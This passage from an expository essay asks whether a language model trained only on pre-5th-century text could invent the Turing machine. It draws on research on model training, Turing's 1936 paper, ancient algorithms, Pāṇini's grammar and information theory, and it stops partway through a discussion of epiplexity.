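# Whether a text-trained model can infer ideas that go beyond its training data

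## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that writes text after training on a very large amount of text by people. It is an open question how far its output can go beyond what those people knew, and the answer affects what such programs could contribute to science and mathematics. To make the question precise, suppose a model's training corpus, meaning all the text its developers train it on, contains nothing from after the 5th century AD. Could the model arrive at the idea of a Turing machine? Alan Turing described this imaginary device in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules.

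For the model in the thought experiment to arrive at the idea of a Turing machine, it would have to define the device and use it, for instance by showing that one such machine can imitate all the others. Producing a sentence that happens to mention a tape and some rules would not be enough. Being able to act as a Turing machine would not be enough either, because a system can be a computing machine without having the idea of one. A language model that takes its own output back in as input can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, even if its parameters are random and it has learned nothing.

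Several researchers have asked similar questions. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, proposed training models on text up to a chosen past date, perhaps as early as AD 200, and testing whether they can reinvent later ideas. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe such a model, talkie, trained on English text up to the end of 1930. They suggest that it could be tested on later discoveries, such as Turing's 1936 paper. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model with text only up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can a language model discover heliocentrism* describes an experiment that trained a model on astronomy from before Copernicus. A friend of the author prompted the experiment by remarking that a language model probably could not have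 invented complex numbers.

The 5th-century version is much harder than the test with text from 1930. By 1930, mathematicians had already posed the problem that Turing's paper later solved. A model trained on a 5th-century corpus would have to work out some fourteen centuries of later mathematics itself or do without it.

### How a language model learns

Pre-training, the first stage, repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training procedure compares those probabilities with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make that word a little more probable. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model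 gave it. In base 2, the penalty is one bit for a word with probability 1/2 and ten bits for a word with probability 1/1,024. Training lowers the average penalty. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the finished model works in much the same way. It takes a prompt, calculates what is most likely to come next and produces a continuation.

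A model cannot get its average prediction error very low by memory alone. A corpus full of worked sums contains only some of the possible sums, so a model that has learned a procedure for adding will predict the answer to an unfamiliar sum better than one that has only stored a list of answers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that models learn most of what they know about language and the world by learning to predict text.

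Pre-training also biases a model towards likely text. As Evans points out in *Vintage Large Language Models*, it trains a model to imitate what people wrote, not to say true things or propose scientific laws. If nearly every astronomer in the corpus puts the Earth at the centre, the most likely continuation of a sentence about the heavens puts it there too, whatever else the weights may contain. On most prompts, a base model (one fresh from pre-training) that predicted 5th-century prose perfectly would write like a 5th-century author, and so would not mention Turing machines.

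Developers therefore usually train the base model further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this post-training includes both training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that checks answers. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, the program marks each final answer right or wrong, and the training changes the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. Many models trained this way write out long intermediate working, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

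Researchers disagree about whether training on checked answers adds new ability or brings out ability the model already gained in pre-training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that under the standard method, a model gets no reward when all its attempts at a problem fail, so it learns nothing from the problems that most need a new way of thinking.

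Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a post-trained model's ability its base model already had. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a small base model gave the right answer 10.0% of the time and the post-trained version 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions, substituting the trained model's choice of token only where the two models preferred different ones, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution already, but the substitutions still had a large effect, since each one changes everything the base model writes after it.

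Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a model can gain a new ability by getting better at individual steps. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right with probability 0.3, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and 128 attempts will all fail about 73% of the time. If the probability for each step rises to 0.7, the model solves the whole problem about 17% of the time, and eight attempts will usually include a correct one. Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on problems of two to five operations. Success rates on the longer problems followed the product of the step probabilities fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

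These findings are compatible. Training on checked answers can make a long chain of familiar steps reliable, but neither experiment shows it adding a kind of step that the base model never took. If that holds for larger models and longer training, which is far from certain, the outcome of the thought experiment depends largely on whether a base model pre-trained on 5th-century text would at least occasionally take each of the steps that lead to the Turing machine.

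The thought experiment also depends on a knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest text that developers intend to include in the training corpus. Later knowledge can still get in through misdated documents or an editor's introduction to an old book, which researchers call leakage. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for anachronisms, but their model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. Telling a present-day model to act as if its cutoff were earlier can't replace retraining, because the instruction does not reliably remove what the model learned from later text, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes. Post-training can also cause leakage. For example, a checker that rewarded a 5th-century model for each move towards Turing's definition would be giving it 20th-century knowledge.

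### Four meanings of "beyond the training data"

The mildest way to go beyond a text is to draw a consequence that its authors left unstated. Suppose generations of observers record the dates of eclipses without noticing that the dates they have written down follow a cycle. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) suggests that a model trained on human observations of the sky could conceivably recover such cycles and so predict better than the observers. The model would also have to assume that the cycle will continue, which the record does not strictly contain. Logicians call everything that follows from a set of statements its deductive closure, and it includes far more than anyone knows. For example, Euclid's axioms of geometry imply many theorems that nobody had proved by the year 500.

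A model might instead produce a new combination of known ideas. A reader who learned about water wheels in one book and stone-cutting saws in another could propose a water-powered saw, even if neither author had thought of it. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* discusses theories of innovation that trace discoveries in general to such combinations.

New facts about the world are different, because the text may not determine them. For example, a small telescope shows four moons of Jupiter, but nothing in a 5th-century library implies that there are four rather than three or nine. A model trained on that library could guess the number, but it would have no grounds for the guess, and someone would still have to check it by observation.

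The last meaning is a concept that no author had. *Nothing from Something* (2026) reports a small test of this with the number zero. Its models, built on the old GPT-2 design, learned arithmetic without zero and then faced problems that required it. These problems were hard for the models, but earlier training on ordinary language made them easier. Zero brings new rules as well as a new symbol, since adding it changes nothing and dividing by it is undefined.

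The Turing machine is mainly a new concept, like zero. A traveller or an astronomer could not have observed it and reported it, and nobody could have deduced it from Euclid before someone defined it. Much can be deduced from the definition, including Turing's proof that no mechanical method can decide certain questions. The hard part for the model would therefore be coming up with the definition.

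How sharply a new concept differs from a new combination of old ones is debatable. A 5th-century reader could find rough counterparts for the parts of a Turing machine: a scroll for the tape, letters for the symbols, a list of instructions for the table of rules. *How are scientific concepts birthed?* (2026) tries to write down formal rules by which physicists form new concepts out of older ones, using Einstein's route to relativity as its example. If rules like these also covered mathematics, the difficulty of inventing the Turing machine would lie in searching a vast number of possible constructions and recognising the right one.

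### Three senses of "can"

Someone who says that a model could never invent the Turing machine may not disagree with someone who says one could, because the first may be thinking of existing models and the second of what is possible in principle.

An ideal reasoner with unlimited time could, almost trivially, produce any idea that can be written down. A definition of the Turing machine, for example, is a finite string of letters, so a process that writes out every possible string, shortest first, will eventually reach it, along with an immense quantity of nonsense. The reasoner would also need some reason to pick that string out. The more useful question is therefore whether 5th-century texts contain a problem that the concept would solve, or some other standard by which it would seem worth keeping.

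A different claim is that present kinds of model could do it, given enough text and computing power. Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, says a model might need 50 trillion words. Levine and colleagues had 260 billion tokens from before 1931, and much less text survives from before the year 500. On this reading, the question is partly about what a model could do if the ancient world had left far more text. Evans suggests that developers could enlarge an old corpus by having a model paraphrase and rearrange its documents. That would add words without adding to what the original writers knew, and experiments would have to show whether it helps a model invent anything.

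The strictest sense of the question requires a demonstration by an existing model, with a training corpus that others have checked for leakage and an output they can inspect. One clear success would settle the question in the other two senses as well, but a failure would settle much less, because the model might have been too small, or its text too scarce or too badly transcribed.

### Reasoning and recombination

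Even if the model defined the Turing machine correctly, we would not know whether it had done so by recombination or by reasoning. Recombination means producing output by joining or varying patterns already in the corpus, without working out what follows from them. Reasoning means reaching a conclusion by steps that each depend on the content of the earlier ones, so that changing a premise changes the conclusion as it should. For example, a model could be asked how long a store of grain will feed forty men, and then asked again with each man's ration doubled. A model that reasons will halve its answer, while one that recombines may repeat whatever figure usually appears in problems about forty men and a granary.

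*TimeCapsule* (2026) contains a good example of recombination. Given the word "computer", its model, which has a 19th-century horizon, moved by association to calculation, then to statistics, and ended with a description of a "hypertrophied lung". The paper calls this a "logically constrained inference" from what the period knew. That seems generous, because although the associations belong to the period, nothing in the example shows that any step depended on a claim made in the previous one.

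Recombination in this sense is a way of producing an answer, so an answer that combines ideas in a new way need not come from recombination. A model could propose the water-powered saw because it had worked out that a turning wheel can push a blade back and forth, or because "wheel" and "saw" both tend to appear near "mill".

A model's chain of thought is not enough to tell which of these happened. Training on checked answers rewards only the final answer, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that after such training, a model's chain of thought can have little influence on its answer. On the tasks where this happened, training without a chain of thought improved accuracy about as much.

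A single answer can also involve both. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied small models that learned four-digit addition from examples that included some wrong answers. The models memorised the wrong answers and repeated them for those sums, but their internal mechanism for adding correctly still worked, and the memorised answers relied on it. Similarly, a model trained on 5th-century text could borrow the layout of a proof from Euclid and still work out each line itself.

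## The Turing machine and what 5th-century writers already had

Turing's 1936 paper contains four separate achievements, and a model trained on 5th-century text might manage some of them without the others. Turing starts from the idea of a procedure that a person can carry out by following rules. He gives a definition meant to cover every such procedure. He treats the description of one machine as input for another, which leads to a single machine that can do the work of all the others. He also proves that no machine can answer certain questions. The idea of such procedures was common in the ancient world, and ancient writers had pieces of the other three achievements.

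### A person calculating on squared paper

In 1936 a "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) asked what such a person can do during a calculation, and broke the work into steps so simple that a machine could clearly do them too.

The person writes symbols on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. The second dimension is only a convenience, so Turing replaced the page with a single strip of squares, the tape. There are finitely many different symbols, because an infinite set would include some too alike to tell apart. A long numeral is a sequence of symbols rather than a single one, because a reader cannot take it in at a glance. To tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, for example, one has to compare them figure by figure.

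The person can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. Turing assumed finitely many "states of mind" as well, meaning whatever the person has to remember about the stage the work has reached. If there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the person would confuse them, and anyone who seems to need more complicated states of mind can write more notes on the tape instead. Finally, the work breaks down into very simple steps, each of which changes at most one symbol or shifts the person's attention to a square a short, fixed distance away. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine the next step and the next state of mind.

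Because "state of mind" might seem too vague for mathematics, Turing gave a second version, in which the person does one step, leaves the desk and forgets everything. To carry on later, the person needs a written note, which replaces the state of mind and contains instructions for doing the next step and writing the next note.

Turing accepted that all such arguments are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and he supported them with other kinds of evidence. Machines of his type can compute π, e and every real number that solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. His definition also picks out the same procedures as a very different one by Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton.

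### A machine that adds one

A Turing machine has a finite set of states, a finite set of symbols (including the blank) and a finite table of rules. It reads one square of its tape at a time. For each combination of a state and a symbol, the table gives the symbol to write in that square, the move to make (one square left, one square right or none) and the next state.

Using the following table, the machine adds 1 to a binary number, in which the places from right to left stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It begins on the leftmost digit, in the state "seek".

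| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven. The machine moves right across the four digits, reaches a blank and steps back onto the last digit in the state "carry". It changes that 1 to 0 and moves left, then changes the next 1 to 0 and moves left again. It changes the 0 there to 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The state "carry" is like a schoolchild remembering to carry the one. The six rules work for a number of any length, and the last rule is for numbers such as 111, which needs an extra digit to become 1000.

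Turing's own machines work a little differently, because they are not supposed to stop. They start with a blank tape and print an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. His first example prints 010101… and has four states. He called a machine "circle-free" if it keeps printing digits forever, and "circular" if it prints only finitely many.

### Machines as input for other machines

A table of rules is itself text, and Turing showed how to turn it into a number. He numbered the states and the symbols, wrote each rule as a string of letters, and replaced the letters with digits. If "carry" is state 2, and the symbols 0 and 1 are numbered 1 and 2, then the rule for changing a 1 to a 0 while carrying becomes 311322324311. The rules joined together make one long whole number, from which anyone can recover the entire machine.

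The universal machine starts with a description of this kind on its tape. It then writes out, in order, each situation the described machine would pass through. A situation consists of the contents of that machine's tape, the square being read and the machine's current state. To get from one situation to the next, the universal machine finds the current state and symbol, searches the description for the matching rule, and copies out the situation with the change the rule requires. With one fixed table of rules, it can therefore simulate any other Turing machine, given that machine's description.

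### A question no machine can decide

Every machine now has a number. Suppose one machine, the tester, could work out from any number whether it describes a circle-free machine. An engineer could then build a second machine that would go through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the tester to discard any that don't describe a circle-free machine. It would use the universal machine to find the first digit of the first remaining machine's output, the second digit of the second machine's output, and so on. Each time it would print the opposite digit, 0 for 1 and 1 for 0.

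The new machine would print digits forever, so it would be circle-free and appear somewhere on the list of circle-free machines. If it were the fiftieth machine on the list, its fiftieth digit would have to be the opposite of itself. That is impossible, so the tester cannot exist.

This is a form of the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor published in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. The name comes from writing the sequences one under another, so that the digits to be reversed lie on a diagonal. Turing concluded that a list of the sequences machines compute does exist, since each sequence has a number, but that no machine can produce it. He saw that a careless use of the diagonal argument would seem to show that there is no such list.

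He also worried that the proof, although sound, might leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave most space to a version in which the new machine prints the digits unchanged. When it reaches its own number, it has to find its next digit by running a copy of itself. The copy reaches the same point and has to do the same, so the digit never appears.

The paper then turns to the Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes this as the problem of whether one general method can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. First-order logic is a formal language built from words such as "not", "and", "all" and "some". Turing first used the fact that no such tester exists to show that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0. He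 then constructed a logical formula for each machine that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. A method for deciding provability would therefore also decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0, so there is no such method.

### Procedures in ancient mathematics

Kleene, a student of Church's who took part in the work, points out in his history *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981) that mathematicians had used particular algorithms for more than two thousand years, including those in Euclid's *Elements*. The most famous finds the largest number that divides two others exactly. It repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Starting with 48 and 18, it gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6, so the answer is 6.

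Euclid proved that the method works for every pair of whole numbers. In a later book of the *Elements* he applied it to lengths, and showed that if the subtraction never ends, the two lengths have no common measure. The side and diagonal of a square are an example. So in about 300 BC Euclid was already drawing a conclusion from a procedure that runs forever, a possibility that is also central to Turing's proof.

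Chinese users of counting rods came closer to Turing's picture of a person at work. The *Sunzi Suanjing*, a manual probably written around AD 400, explains how to set out the rods in columns for units, tens, hundreds and so on. It shows how to multiply 81 by 81 one pair of digits at a time, adding 6,400, 80, 80 and 1 to reach 6,561. Each column is empty or holds one of nine patterns of rods, and the user changes only a few rods at each step. A modern reader could describe the whole operation in Turing's terms fairly easily. The manual teaches methods one by one and does not discuss what they have in common.

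The Indian astronomer Aryabhata finished his *Aryabhatiya* in AD 499, just inside the limit of the thought experiment. It includes a method for finding a number that leaves given remainders when divided by two other numbers. The method begins with repeated division, much like Euclid's procedure, and then works back through the results. This shows that ancient mathematicians could use one procedure as part of a longer one.

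None of these texts defines procedures in general, but Greek writers did something similar for geometrical constructions. Euclid's first three postulates permit a geometer to join two points with a straight line, extend a line and draw a circle, and his plane constructions use only these operations. In his commentary on the first book of the *Elements*, Proclus, who taught in Athens in the 5th century, reported the view that postulates are to constructions what axioms are to theorems.

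Once the permitted steps are fixed, a mathematician can ask which problems they can't solve. In the 4th century, Pappus of Alexandria held that earlier geometers had failed to divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with straight lines and circles because those means could not solve that kind of problem. He was right, but nobody proved it until Pierre Wantzel in 1837. Pappus's claim is probably the closest ancient mathematics came to Turing's result that there are problems no machine can solve.

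Greek logicians also studied whole systems of rules. Aristotle used letters to stand for any terms, and showed that all the valid forms of argument in his system reduce to two. The Stoics, a later school, named five basic forms and held that every valid argument could be built from them. That is a general claim about reasoning, similar to Turing's about calculation, but no surviving Stoic text turns reasoning into a procedure for manipulating symbols.

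### Pāṇini's grammar

The strongest case for an ancient idea of computation comes from linguistics. Pāṇini, who probably lived in the 4th century BC, described Sanskrit in the *Aṣṭādhyāyī*. It has 3,959 rules in eight chapters, by the count in Bhavana's *Computing Processes and Pāṇini's Aṣṭādhyāyī*, and grammarians have passed it down largely by memory.

Many of the rules replace one piece of a word with another. For example, the vowels i, u, ṛ and ḷ become y, v, r and l when another vowel follows, so *dadhi atra* ("yoghurt here") becomes *dadhy atra*. Pāṇini expressed this rule in three words, *iko yaṇ aci*. Each word is a code name for a list of sounds. The genitive case marks the sounds to replace, the nominative marks their replacements, and the locative marks the sounds that must follow. The sentence would be meaningless in ordinary Sanskrit. Other rules attach temporary markers to words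 to control later steps in the derivation, and further rules then remove the markers. Some rules also specify how to apply other rules.

In *Pāṇini grammar is the earliest known computing language*, Kadvany argues that this amounts to a modern formal system. In the 1920s, the logician Emil Post rediscovered the technique of controlling a derivation with extra markers, and he later proved that systems of this kind can carry out any computation. Kadvany concludes that Pāṇini's notation has the same potential and, with a few new symbols, could express any set of replacement rules.

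Kadvany also notes limits to the comparison. Pāṇini was describing sentences, not trying to calculate, and could not have conceived of Post's proof. Choosing and applying his rules takes expertise and sometimes subjective judgement, whereas Turing's definition allows neither. Scholars still disagree about what to do when two rules conflict. Rishi Rajpopat's 2021 Cambridge thesis attracted wide publicity for an algorithm said to settle the matter, but Scharf (2022) wrote in *Review of Rajpopat* that the claim needed examination.

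A more technical doubt concerns how much the rules can compute. Linguists rank systems of rules by the sets of strings they can produce, with Turing machines at the top and finite-state machines, which have states but no tape to write on, at the bottom. A finite-state machine cannot even produce exactly the set of strings in which a row of a's precedes an equal number of b's, because it cannot keep count of an arbitrarily long row. The rank of Pāṇini's system depends largely on whether a rule can apply to its own output.

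One of Pāṇini's rules allows a speaker to double a consonant, so that *atra* ("here") becomes *attra*. Taken literally, the rule could apply again to give *atttra*, and so on without end. Pāṇini cannot have wanted that, so he must have assumed some restriction. Penn and Kiparsky (2012), in *On Pāṇini and the Generative Capacity of Contextualized Replacement Systems*, believe the restriction was that no rule may apply twice in the same surroundings. This would still leave the notation very powerful, though they think Pāṇini used very little of that power. Lowe, in *Revisiting Pāṇini's generative power*, argues for a stricter principle, that no rule may rewrite its own output, which would reduce the system's power to that of a finite-state machine.

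Lowe's best evidence that rules could not normally repeat is an exception. Pāṇini's rule for changing the ending *-ire* to *-re* contains a word that traditional commentators read as a dual, the grammatical form for exactly two things. They took it as permission to apply the rule twice, which would be unnecessary if rules could repeat anyway. The argument is persuasive, but it relies on later grammarians' reading of an ambiguous ending.

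Lowe's finding does not refute Kadvany's main claim. In the abstract posted as *Earliest known computing language* (2016), Kadvany accepts that the grammar itself is computationally limited, but says that the language in which Pāṇini stated his rules could be used to define any other system of rules. This claim is about what a later reader could do with the notation. Like a language model with random parameters, the notation can have the power to compute without the idea of a Turing machine being present. Pāṇini had an exact notation for rules, and some of his rules governed other rules. But he did not suggest that his notation could express every procedure, and he had no set of rules that could take any other set as input and carry it out.

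### The missing tools and the missing question

A 5th-century reader lacked much of the mathematics that Turing relied on. The lack of symbolic algebra is the least serious gap. Diophantus had used abbreviations for an unknown number and its powers in the 3rd century, but mathematicians did not write general formulas with letters until the 16th. Formulas make it much easier to discuss the nth digit of the nth sequence, but one can explain both the machine and the main proof in ordinary words.

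Doing without Cantor's diagonal argument would have been harder. Euclid had a simpler argument of a similar type, which showed how to find a prime number missing from any finite list of primes. Cantor showed how to find a sequence missing from any infinite list of infinite sequences, but Aristotle had taught that infinite collections never exist as completed wholes. The Greeks also knew the liar paradox, about a person who says "I am lying", so they had seen what can go wrong when a statement denies itself. As far as surviving texts show, nobody combined these ideas into a method of proof.

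Formalised proof began much later, with Gottlob Frege in 1879. In a formal system, a proof is a finite string of symbols that a clerk could check without understanding it. Stoic logic was a step in this direction, but the question of whether a given statement is provable has no exact meaning without a complete formal system.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to code the statements of such a system as numbers, and Turing numbered machines on the same principle. Ancient readers would not have found it strange to exchange text for numbers, but they had no reason to do this to a set of instructions. The Greeks used the letters of the alphabet as numerals, so every word had a numerical value, and Aryabhata devised a way to write large numbers as syllables.

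The reason came from David Hilbert. In 1900 he asked for a procedure to decide whether any given equation of a certain type has a whole-number solution. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* calls this a precursor of the decision problem, which Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed in a 1928 logic textbook.

This missing question may matter more than all the missing tools. Writing a procedure down is enough to show that it exists, so Euclid did not need a definition of "procedure". A definition becomes necessary only when someone wants to prove that no procedure exists, because the proof has to rule out every procedure, including those nobody has thought of. Ancient mathematicians, who were looking for new methods, had little reason to say what all methods have in common. It may be no coincidence that Pappus suspected a task was beyond the permitted means in geometry, where Euclid had listed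 those means.

Turing's analysis of the person at the desk uses almost none of the mathematics developed after the 5th century. A teacher of that time could have explained it to a pupil with a wax tablet, yet nobody proposed even this part of the theory in the following fourteen centuries. The delay is easier to understand if the main obstacle was thinking to ask the question rather than a lack of mathematical tools.

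The wording of the prompt would therefore matter a great deal for a model trained on 5th-century text. Asking the model to prove that no procedure can settle every mathematical question would give it the question its corpus lacks. That experiment would still be worthwhile, but success would show less than if the model had raised the question itself. Running the test both ways would help show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the question.

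### A discovery that needs no measurements

None of the missing items is an observation of nature. Turing's argument does depend on some facts about people, such as their inability to tell long numerals apart at a glance. Post (1936), who gave a very similar analysis in *Finite Combinatory Processes*, hoped that the definition would come to have the standing of a natural law. He thought it concerned a limit on human mathematical powers and would need continual verification. But anyone in the 5th century could have checked these facts about people at a writing desk.

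The theory of relativity is different, because Einstein also drew on measurements that nobody could have made in the ancient world. A model trained on 5th-century text might reason perfectly well and still fail to arrive at relativity because it lacked the data. If it did write down the theory, it would be guessing, as with the moons of Jupiter.

The Turing machine is therefore a cleaner test of inference. If a model failed, missing measurements could not be the reason. A success would also be easier to recognise, because a reader can run a proposed table by hand, as with 1011 above, and check the undecidability proof line by line, without making any observations.

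### How near the idea was in 1931

In 1931, mathematics had no precise definition of a function that an algorithm can calculate. By 1936, Church, Turing and Post had each published one, and Gödel had presented another in lectures. All four definitions turned out to cover the same functions.

Church was trying to build a new foundation for logic, not to define procedures. His students Kleene and Barkley Rosser eventually proved that his system was inconsistent, but one part of it survived. This was the lambda calculus, a notation for functions in which all calculation consists of substituting one expression into another. The number 2, for example, is the expression for applying a function twice. At first it was not clear that the notation could express even subtracting 1. Kleene worked out how to do it early in 1932, when Church had almost convinced himself that it was impossible.

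As the list of successes grew, Church proposed that the lambda calculus could express every function that people can calculate by rule. Kleene tried to refute this with a diagonal argument, but realised that no one could carry out the diagonal step by rule, and became a supporter overnight. This is some evidence that the question doesn't have to come first, since Church's group had the notation before they saw what it might define. But they were working among people who had just read Gödel and were thinking about what formal systems can and cannot do.

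Gödel at first called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter from Church that Kleene quotes. By 1946 he was calling the existence of an exact definition "a kind of miracle", a phrase used as the subtitle of *1936*, a short tribute to Post and Turing. Turing's analysis of the human calculator helps explain why his version was easier to accept. Church conceded in *Review of On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* that Turing's version made the connection with the ordinary idea of calculation immediately evident, without preliminary theorems.

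Post's version is very close to Turing's. A worker moves along an endless row of boxes and follows a numbered list of directions. The worker can mark a box, erase a mark, move one box left or right, and check whether the current box has a mark. The journal received the paper on 7 October 1936, before Turing's had appeared in print, and its editor added a note that Post had written it independently of Turing. Post did know of Church's work. Turing learned of it only as he was about to send off his own paper, and added an appendix to show that his definition agrees with Church's.

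These people were not fully independent of one another, but they all had Cantor's argument, formal logic, Hilbert's question and Gödel's coding, which a 5th-century reader lacked. With these, several of them reached the idea within about five years. Scholars had Euclid and Pāṇini for some two thousand years and did not reach it from those texts alone. That does not prove the step from the ancient texts was impossible, since few people can have read both authors and hardly anyone was looking for a general theory of procedures. A model could at least have the Greek, Chinese and Sanskrit texts in the same corpus.

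Even talkie, which Levine and colleagues trained on text up to 1930, would face a harder task than Turing did. Its corpus should not include Gödel's 1931 paper and is mostly in English, while Hilbert and Ackermann posed the decision problem in German.

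## How inference from text could go past what its authors knew

Turing needed no measurements to make his discovery. Information theory strictly limits what anyone can learn about the world from a text, but that limit does not apply to mathematics.

### What a text can carry about the world

The 5th-century model stands at the end of a chain. The world influences what people write, the text shapes the model, and the model produces an output. Let W be some fact about the world, T the text, M the model and O the output. The mutual information I(W;T) is the number of bits by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the fact, on average. If the world can affect the output only through the text, then

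I(W;O) ≤ I(W;M) ≤ I(W;T).

A model's output cannot carry more information about the world than its training text did, however the model processes that text. This follows from the data-processing inequality.

In the example of Jupiter's moons, suppose the corpus leaves every number from one to eight equally likely to be the number a small telescope would show, which is three bits of uncertainty. A model that guesses at random will get the right answer, four, one time in eight, but its readers will still have three bits of uncertainty, because a wrong guess would have looked the same.

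The limit applies to the whole corpus, so a model could still go past what any single author knew. If twenty scribes copied a date and each made different mistakes, a model that compares the copies can recover the date more reliably than any of the scribes. Texts also carry information that nobody meant to record. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, says that networks trained only on text learn that red is more like orange than like blue. He explains that information about colour leaks into text slowly, but there is a great deal of text.

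The chain from world to text to output is no longer the only path if information about the world can reach the output by another route. Leakage is one such route, and experiments are another. A model that can point a telescope, or ask someone to roll a ball down a slope and report what happens, receives information that was not in the corpus. A tool that only calculates does not add information about the world, though it may let the model work out far more from what it has.

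Turing's theorem differs from the moons because it is true whatever the world is like. Information theory measures how far a message narrows down the possibilities, and here there is only one possibility. Both sides of the inequality are zero, so it is satisfied but rules nothing out. Yet it seems absurd to say that a theorem contains no information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar case of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a short learning procedure and ended with megabytes of chess knowledge in its weights, yet by the usual measures it had learned almost nothing.

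### How a deduction can be news

The puzzle is older than information theory. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill considered the argument that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and therefore Socrates is mortal. In the passage discussed by The Logic Museum, he concluded that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove, because anyone who asserts that all men are mortal has already asserted it of Socrates. Mill thought the real inference came earlier, when people generalized from the deaths they had observed.

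D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, explain how the modern theory of information makes it harder to see how deduction could teach anyone anything new. On that theory, a statement with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so less probable statements carry more information. A conclusion follows from some premises exactly when the statement "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" holds in every possible case. That statement has probability 1, so it carries no information. Someone who knew Euclid's axioms would then learn nothing from his theorems. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" in 1973.

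The philosopher Carl Hempel argued that theorems are new only psychologically, because their information was in the axioms all along and we hadn't noticed it. Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see by inspection what follows from what. For simple logic built from "and", "or" and "not", a truth table does this by listing every combination of true and false. But ten basic statements need 1,024 rows, and a hundred need more than 10³⁰. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that first-order logic has no general procedure for deciding what follows from what. Hintikka therefore found it "well-nigh absurd" to measure information in a way that nobody could calculate, since people use the idea of information to take stock of what they know.

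Hintikka proposed two measures of information. Depth information includes everything the premises imply, so deduction never increases it. Surface information is what a reasoner can calculate, and it grows when a step of the argument brings in new objects. For instance, to prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, a geometer draws a line that was not part of the triangle. A serious gap in the theory is that only some deductions in first-order logic increase surface information, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014). The rest still count as uninformative, as do all deductions in the simpler logic of truth tables.

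D'Agostino and Floridi look instead at the temporary assumptions a deduction requires. Suppose that either the cook or the porter has the key. If the cook has it, the door is open, and if the porter has it, the door is open. To conclude that the door is open, a reasoner assumes first that the cook has the key, then that the porter does. D'Agostino and Floridi call such assumptions, which the premises don't contain, "virtual information". They rank deductions by how many of these assumptions the reasoner has to hold at once, one inside another. For any fixed limit on that number, a computer can check what follows in a manageable time, but the time grows as the limit rises.

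Their system covers only the logic of truth tables, but Turing's proof has a similar structure. It assumes that a tester for circle-free machines exists, follows the consequences to a contradiction, and then drops the assumption. Readers who already accept every premise can still learn something from the proof, because they had not worked out those consequences.

### Information for a reasoner with limited time

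Finzi and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement. They imagine a reasoner who can run only programs that finish within some time limit T. Each program assigns probabilities to the data, and its score is the sum of two lengths: the length of the program itself in bits, and the average number of bits of surprise that remain when the program predicts the data. If P* is the program with the lowest total, then

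epiplexity S_T = length of P*

time-bounded entropy H_T = average of log₂(1/P*(data)).

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure the reasoner can learn from the data. Time-bounded entropy measures the part of the data that still looks random to the reasoner. Both are low for the sequence 010101…, because a tiny program predicts it. Coin tosses have high entropy but low epiplexity, because they are unpredictable and have no structure to learn.

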